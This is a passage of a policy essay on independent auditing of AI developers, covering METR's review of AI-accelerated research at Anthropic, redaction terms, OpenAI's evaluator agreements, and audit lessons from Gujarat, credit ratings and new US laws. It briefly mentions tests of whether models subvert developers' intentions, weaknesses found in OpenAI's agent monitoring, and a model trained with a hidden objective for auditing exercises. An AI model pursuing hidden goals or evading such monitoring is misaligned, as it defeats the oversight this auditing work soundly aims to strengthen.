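The main measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

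The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore fairly good, but the factor of two is much less certain. METR's own team disagreed about it, and the published estimate is the view of most of the staff who worked on the project.

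METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress has doubled, a simple reading is that Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI adds the other 0.8. METR calls its 80% guess very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

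Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers, estimating in informal Slack polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity gains don't make the whole company equally more productive. For example, staff might do half of the work of improving a model 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The whole job would then take 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, making it only about 1.8 times as fast.

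METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as shortages of data or computing power, and found no evidence of serious ones. It has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. That is a good argument for deep access, since an evaluator who left after two weeks would have reached a different conclusion, though a twelfth week might have changed the conclusion again.

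METR says the estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress in its early years was unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

### Two versions of one risk report

Also on November 5, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said publicly about this subject in its August risk report. Anthropic uses these reports to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR had read both the public version and a private one.

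*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

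The public sentence may have been technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But no measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was going twice as fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

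Only somebody with both versions could have found this out. METR's criticism is also some evidence that working closely with the company hadn't made METR reluctant to contradict it. METR (2026) had already written in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

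The factor of two also matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of published safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The 2025 version of the policy described this as a year that brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and wrote that it "looks like" the company had already crossed the threshold.

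That was her own reading, and it may well be right, but METR's estimate isn't enough to confirm it, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the 2025 policy used an earlier baseline and a different measure, based on computing power. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, has promised a report on where the company stands. There is a clear case for involving outside evaluators here, because the company sets, measures and interprets the threshold by itself.

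### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the missing material was important to the findings.

METR used that right at the start of its report, where it says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR complains that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, given the stakes. METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers are both unsure how to fit the evidence together, so outsiders might reasonably have read it differently if they could have seen all of it.

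Anthropic admits that it redacted a lot. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he says that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

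This reason is serious, because if a new training method accounts for half of the speed-up, describing it could easily do more harm than good. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any detailed evidence about the speed of research, including evidence that embarrasses Anthropic, and Anthropic alone decides when it applies. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it commercial reasons to care about what investors and competitors learned.

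A reader can still check a few things:

- She can look at released models. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can rerun many of the public tests for themselves.
- She can wait. If Anthropic releases Model 2, Model 3 or Model 4, outsiders can test them and see whether they are as capable as METR's estimate implies. Anthropic would have to say which released model is which.
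- She can read METR's table of the important evidence, which shows what it could and couldn't discuss. According to METR, its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.
- She can compare METR's report with the one McCandlish promised, though both rest on the same company's data.

She can't check the finding about bottlenecks because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted that analysis. That is unfortunate, because METR has little confidence in this finding and it is the most informative one about the future.

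Redactions aren't always this heavy. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had left out of its report on GPT-5: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of it affected the conclusions. In early 2026, METR spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

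A statement that there were "no important redactions" covers only what somebody cut from the evaluator's text, so it can be true of a report whose readers can't see most of the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on internal evidence that the public never saw. METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

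### Other companies, other terms

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement the same summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. An escort accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

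The outside evaluators found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but they haven't verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expect more openness next time.

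In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic granted such access in October. McCandlish describes that arrangement as separate from METR's assessment, which began earlier.

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources it considers necessary for a given assessment, whereas an employee can look around. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

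Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is nearly four times as much work as METR put in at Anthropic. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Thorough tests, including attempts to provoke such behavior, don't bring it out.
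3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards it, somebody would be able to tell.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and access to researchers who can explain them.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an assessment. It may still make the models safer, but it is less useful to an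 outsider who wants to check OpenAI's claims.

The evaluators' announcements differ most on what they may publish:

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Right to publish | Right to disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Three weeks, July 21 to August 11 | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks, August 12 to October 29 | Overall conclusions freely; Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Yes, including whether the findings depended on redacted material |
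| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Yes, including how the redactions affect the conclusions |

In the earlier example, the developer might want the nine missing test results left out of the institute's report. Under the terms of the OpenAI pilot, the institute could publish a summary that doesn't mention them, and the hospital would never know anything was missing. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the report could say that the developer had removed evidence important to the findings on retesting. Under Apollo's terms, the institute could also explain how the missing evidence weakens its conclusions.

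Under another useful rule in Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. The rule will be hard to apply because a finding can be both unfavorable and confidential. For example, a list of skipped tests embarrasses the developer and also shows an attacker which versions nobody checked.

Companies have reasons for wanting tight terms. CNA mentions their fear that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, and METR works with several competitors at once. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. But each evaluator a company lets in is also another organisation that attackers might break into. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later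 probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators need employees who are willing to speak frankly about what the files leave out, such as a decision that nobody recorded or a test that an engineer knew was meaningless.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them have linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies any connection.

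Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the relevant records are inside OpenAI. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and talking to an evaluator can't excuse everything. But the dispute may affect future assessments whoever is right. An engineer who has read about it may decide it is safest to answer an awkward question by saying she doesn't remember, and the evaluator won't be able to tell that she is holding back.

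Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from a discussion with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the institute that her manager ordered her to skip the nine tests. Under a rule like Apollo's, the institute would need the developer's confirmation or other evidence, such as an email, to report this. The rule protects the developer against an employee who is mistaken or has a grudge, but an instruction the manager gave aloud, with no witnesses, will probably stay out of the report. Asking the developer to confirm the story may also reveal who told it. According to Mowshowitz, former safety researchers at OpenAI consider the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

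The institute can reduce these risks by choosing whom to interview instead of accepting the developer's list, and by talking to enough people that no single answer is easy to trace. It can also ask for a clause that forbids retaliation against anyone who answers its questions truthfully, though none of these measures helps much unless employees believe they will be protected.

### Deeper access and greater dependence

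Anyone with an account can repeat a black-box test. If the institute reports 451 acceptable answers and a university gets 380, people will ask why. The institute learns far more from its month in the developer's offices, but nobody else can repeat the visit without the developer's permission. Others therefore have to trust an evaluator's word more as its access deepens.

METR's assessment shows both effects. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, and the internal evidence changed most of their minds. Access to evidence that can persuade experts against their expectations is valuable. But the report largely omits the evidence that persuaded them most, so a reader who shares their original doubts has little to go on beyond the fact that they changed their minds.

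She still has some reason to believe them. METR gave a range instead of a single number, reported disagreements within its own team, and criticized Anthropic's public statements and redactions. These are signs of honesty, but they don't protect against an honest mistake. If METR misread a chart that Anthropic redacted, only Anthropic could notice, and it might have no reason to say so.

Showing the unredacted report to more people without publishing it can reduce the dependence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary. They also suggest sharing the most sensitive material with only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly. A regulator who reads the full text can notice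 if the summary is too favourable. The hospital then relies on both the regulator and the institute, which is better than relying on the institute alone if the regulator has staff who understand the report.

Delayed publication can also help, because commercial secrets lose their value over time. A training method that gives a company an advantage in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2029. The institute could publish a commitment to its unredacted report on the day the redacted version appears, and agree with the developer on a date for releasing the full text. Readers could then judge whether the redactions had been justified, and the institute would have a reason to be careful with its reasoning because people would eventually read it. The later release would not help the hospital, which has to decide now whether to use the model.

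## Choosing, paying and supervising auditors

Suppose the institute spends a month in the developer's offices and reports that the developer released nine of the year's 40 updates without retesting its model. If the developer chose and paid the institute, it can choose another auditor next year. The new auditor might accept an engineer's assurance that he saved the missing results in the wrong folder, and write that the company "generally" retests its model. This can happen without bribes or lies if auditors notice which of them get hired again.

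The hospital would receive a signed report in either case, and it couldn't tell from the signature how strict the auditor had been.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers can rarely measure how much this problem distorts audits, because they need to know the true results as well as what the auditor reported. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) uses both kinds of data from the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure pollution from factories.

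Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

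The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
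4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as below the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading shows compliance without attracting attention, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

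Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, this fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so a switch to better auditors can't explain the change.

Average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

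The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor, and auditors could still win work by being known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses improved accuracy on their own.

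How far this carries over to AI depends on what the auditor is checking. Two engineers who measure the same chimney ten days apart can expect similar readings, and two institutes that test a model on the same 500 safety questions can expect broadly similar results. But two auditors who ask whether managers overrule their safety staff may honestly reach different conclusions, with no way to tell which of them should get the bonus.

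### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. A triple-A grade meant that a security was among the safest investments. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an analyst thought a security didn't deserve the grade, the bank went to a more compliant agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade.

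That figure alone doesn't prove bias, since many people with no securities to sell also misjudged house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to proving it. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring securities judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

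Scholl argues that leniency was the sensible choice for each agency. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for lenient ones came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. An AI auditor could face a similar delay, because a dangerous flaw may take years to show up or may never show up.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law replaced the board with a study, and banks still choose their agencies. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. A smaller change came in 2008, when New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for ratings upfront, so that banks would pay even for ratings they disliked.

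### Who selects the auditor

A developer that picks its own auditor can look for one that understands its systems, which is an advantage because few people have the right mix of skills. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, notes that AI companies often hire away the people who do. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and founded the non-profit AVERI, told Kahn that audit teams could combine staff from accounting firms, cybersecurity firms, AI safety groups and universities.

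Random assignment stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor, but it needs a pool of auditors who can do the same job. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. AI has far fewer, and they do different things, so a simple lottery might assign accountants to study the inner workings of a neural network. An agency could instead draw from a short list of auditors qualified for the task. Even a list of three would stop the developer from punishing an auditor for reporting missing tests by choosing a different one next time.

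A public official could also choose the auditor. That would help if the official knew the field, but a government might use the power to harass a developer it disliked or to protect one it liked. A lottery avoids this problem if anyone can check it. The agency could put its short list in a transparency log and pick from it using a public random number drawn afterwards.

### Who pays

Assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee doesn't cover the work. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the average price of an audit was far below the cost of doing one honestly. An institute paid for two weeks of work on an audit that takes a month will leave things out. A flat fee, set in advance, removes the temptation to underbid other auditors and then do less work.

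The auditor's fee could come from a common fund, as it did in Gujarat. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pool money for AI evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Someone would have to set each company's contribution. A levy based on the computing power used for training would at least be hard to negotiate down.

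Insurers could also push for strict auditors, because they lose money when a lenient one passes a dangerous product. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, which was burning down buildings. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might require audits before covering AI developers or the businesses that use their models. The hospital's own insurer could do this. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed any policy.

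METR relies on donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that it had never accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR also turns down donations made by those companies' employees or at their direction. This rule is strong because the employees often own shares in the companies METR assesses. AVERI has a looser rule and accepts money from current and former employees who aren't executives. Brundage says these donors would like to see more accountability. The difference matters less while AVERI works mainly on policies and standards.

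METR doesn't take fees, but it still isn't independent in every respect. One of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new auditor registry, has heard the same thing from other evaluators and asks what they avoid saying so that they will be given access again. An evaluator might also feel some pressure to find signs of a disaster if most of its money came from donors who expect AI to cause one.

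For-profit evaluators have investors as well as clients. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and other developers, raised $80 million in 2025 in a round led by Redpoint and Sequoia Capital, which also owns part of OpenAI. In the same year, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which has since agreed to study OpenAI's models during training. Readers of either company's reports should know about these ties, though they don't show that either company has softened a finding.

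### Shared interests, changes of job and rotation

A rule barring auditors from having a financial stake in the companies they audit is hard to write because a stake is hard to define. It is unclear whether an auditor has an interest in a developer when the same investment fund owns shares in both, or whether free tokens, which METR received from Anthropic, count as payment. A ban that covers only the audited company would also miss a competitor's stake in the auditor, as in Goodfire's case. Even the audit fee gives the auditor an interest in keeping the client, which is the kind of conflict the rule is meant to prevent.

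Auditors also shouldn't audit work they helped produce. If the institute helps the developer design its retesting procedure in March, it will be reluctant to call the procedure useless in September. In a small field, this rule often excludes the people who know a system best, because they have advised on it.

Cooling-off periods apply to people who move between developers and auditors. An engineer who ran a developer's tests last year shouldn't audit those tests this year, however honest she is. Moves in the other direction may be the bigger danger, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Developers' salaries are tempting, and Barnes explains that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. American law makes auditors wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at a company they audited. The same rule for AI auditors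 would protect their judgement, but it would also deter some good candidates from becoming auditors.

Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client, so that the auditor has less to lose by being strict. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit has to step down from that role after five years, but the firm can stay. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making firms rotate too, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The European Union generally requires a new firm after ten years.

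Rotation alone seems a weak remedy. Gujarat had a three-year limit throughout, and auditors still falsified their readings, presumably because the next plant also wanted a lenient auditor. Rotation also discards what an auditor has learned. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks at Anthropic several times in eleven weeks as it learned more, and a new auditor would have to start over. Instead, the developer could keep the same institute for several years and have a second one re-check part of its work.

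### Re-checks, liability and publication

Re-checks work because a cheating auditor can't tell which reports someone will verify. At the 20% rate used in Gujarat, an auditor that falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance that none of them is re-checked (0.8¹⁰). The checkers there were colleges that audited other kinds of plants and could never compete for these clients. A university could do the same for AI by checking a random fifth of the institute's findings against the developer's records.

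Where no second measurement is possible, a supervisor can plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data. A supervisor could test the institute's visits by asking the developer to remove a few test results from its files beforehand.

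Liability makes an auditor pay for a bad report after the damage is done. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its customers and collapsed. But Scholl points out that an accounting firm that audited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined just $745,000 for its errors. A small evaluator couldn't compensate the victims of a serious AI accident even if a court ordered it to. Heavy liability could also lead auditors to write reports so full of qualifications that a hospital reading them would learn nothing.

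Publication lets others find an auditor's mistakes. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that their peers can judge it. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. The terms that METR and Apollo accepted show how far current practice is from this. Publication isn't always necessary, though. In Gujarat the reports went to the regulator, and plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on them.

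### What New York City's mandate achieved

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits of software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias by race and sex every year, and must post a summary of the results online. The auditor cannot have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

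The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. A common rule of thumb treats any ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't forbid them from using a tool with a low one.

Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers and the required notices to applicants for 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

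Nearly all the published reports had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them, or stopped using the tool before they had to publish anything, so job applicants can learn very little from the reports.

The city enforced the law weakly. New York State's comptroller, who reviews the work of public agencies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. His staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place.

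Laws on the most capable AI models cover only a few well-known companies, so anyone can notice if one of them publishes no audit. But the law still has to define clearly what the audit covers, and someone has to read the reports.

### The new laws on AI audits

| Measure | Does it require an audit? | Who selects the auditor? | Main rule on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions, for companies that sign | The developer | The evaluator must be independent and qualified |
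| Illinois's 2026 law | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | No shared financial interest |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | No conflicting interests, no review of one's own work, a 12-month gap after certain jobs |
| White House accord | The companies promise one, but nothing enforces it | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's expert report (a proposal) | Yes | Possibly the state | A licence that the state can revoke |

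The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have outsiders evaluate models that could pose serious, large-scale risks, and to give outside evaluators free access. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer judges who is qualified.

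The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. From 2028, it will require the largest AI developers to have an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety plans. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, call this the first time any American government has required an outside check on an AI company's safety claims. They point out that the law creates no licence or registry for auditors. An auditor needs only relevant competence, a method consistent with accepted auditing standards and no shared financial interest with the developer.

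The Malackowskis also argue that the specialised evaluation groups are largely ruled out, because many have research relationships with the companies. That seems too strong, since joint research doesn't have to involve a financial interest. The two men founded an AI assurance company, which could gain if those groups stayed out of the market.

The Illinois law has a more basic weakness, which is that an auditor who checks a company against its own plan can't fail it for having a bad plan. If the hospital's developer had promised to retest its model once a year instead of after every update, all 40 updates could pass. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require more. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to find the company's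 safety measures rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

That question would be better, but it would leave much more to the auditor's judgement. Two honest auditors can find the same nine tests missing and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that can choose between them will choose the more lenient one, so the case for taking that choice away is stronger under the FRONTIER Act than under the Illinois law.

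According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California will have a public registry of AI auditors under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. From January 1, 2029, nobody in California may audit compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. Registered auditors must keep their reports for ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limits and what the company should fix, and include a signed statement. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

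SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditor, called an independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it can assess AI risks. It must then report every year on its methods and on any funding that might affect its independence. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. A developer that has one can mention it in court if sued over harm from its model, where the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a modest reward. A larger one would lead more developers to take part, but would also make a lenient verdict more valuable to them.

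In Executive Order N-9-26, issued on September 18, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, so the registry and the application rules for verification organisations are both due in 2027. He also asked a group of experts how to strengthen the system. Their November report, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that the state set minimum safety standards and that independent testing be compulsory during training as well as after release. CalMatters adds that the state would license verification organisations, could revoke their licences, and should consider assigning the organisations to developers itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the organisations would have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

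If California adopted all of these proposals and officials drew lots to assign auditors, it would have something close to Gujarat's first rule, random assignment. It wouldn't necessarily have a common fund. The report proposes a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, but the money would go to a public computing service. The proposals have no legal force until the legislature, which returns on December 7, passes them.

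The White House accord of September 29 requires the least. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It describes four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how to judge independence or what to test, or require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly auditor, withhold the report and still truthfully claim to have kept its promise. The board committee is useful because somebody outside management would at least read the report.

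### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published the idea behind California's verification organisations in 2023. In their proposal, the government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve and test them. Developers choose a body and submit to its checks. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom promotes a similar scheme in which participating developers also get some protection from lawsuits. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised California on its November report, and Fathom helps to fund AVERI.

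Like Brundage and colleagues, supporters doubt that a government department can match private experts. They also expect competition to produce better methods, as laboratories look for tests that are cheaper or catch more faults. Freedman hopes that the arrangement will separate technical facts from political decisions. The arrangement might also expand to cover more risks over time. California's report argues that once auditors can test models for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to have them check for other harms.

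Scholl thinks that if developers choose their verifier, competition will favor the one that works fastest and demands the least the government allows. Customers won't necessarily correct this, because someone who buys an AI system doesn't bear all the harm it might do to others. Official recognition from the government didn't keep credit-rating agencies strict. Scholl considers random assignment a poor solution, because verifiers that get their work by lottery have no reason to develop better tests. He adds that in Fathom's version, the only real penalty verifiers can impose on developers is to drop them as clients.

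The results from Gujarat support Scholl's diagnosis, because auditors there misreported 29% of readings in ordinary conditions even though they could lose their state certificates. But many of the same firms became mostly honest once the rules changed, which counts against his view that private auditing can't put safety first. The accuracy bonuses also suggest a way round his objection to lotteries. An agency can assign clients at random and still give more pay or work to the verifiers that do best in re-checks and planted-fault tests, so that they compete to find problems.

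This works only when somebody can score the verifier's answer. A supervisor can find out within weeks whether a verifier noticed the missing test results, but not whether it was right that a new model had an acceptably low chance of causing a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would rely most on that judgement about risk. Supporters of licensing have a better case for audits of facts and procedures than for audits of catastrophic risk.

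Making audits compulsory could encourage organisations to do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that this tends to happen when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will stage voluntary tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements prevent this. Both may be right, depending on how much the law leaves to the company. Paperwork is less likely to satisfy an auditor who may examine anything than one who is given a checklist.

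### Who supervises the licensing body

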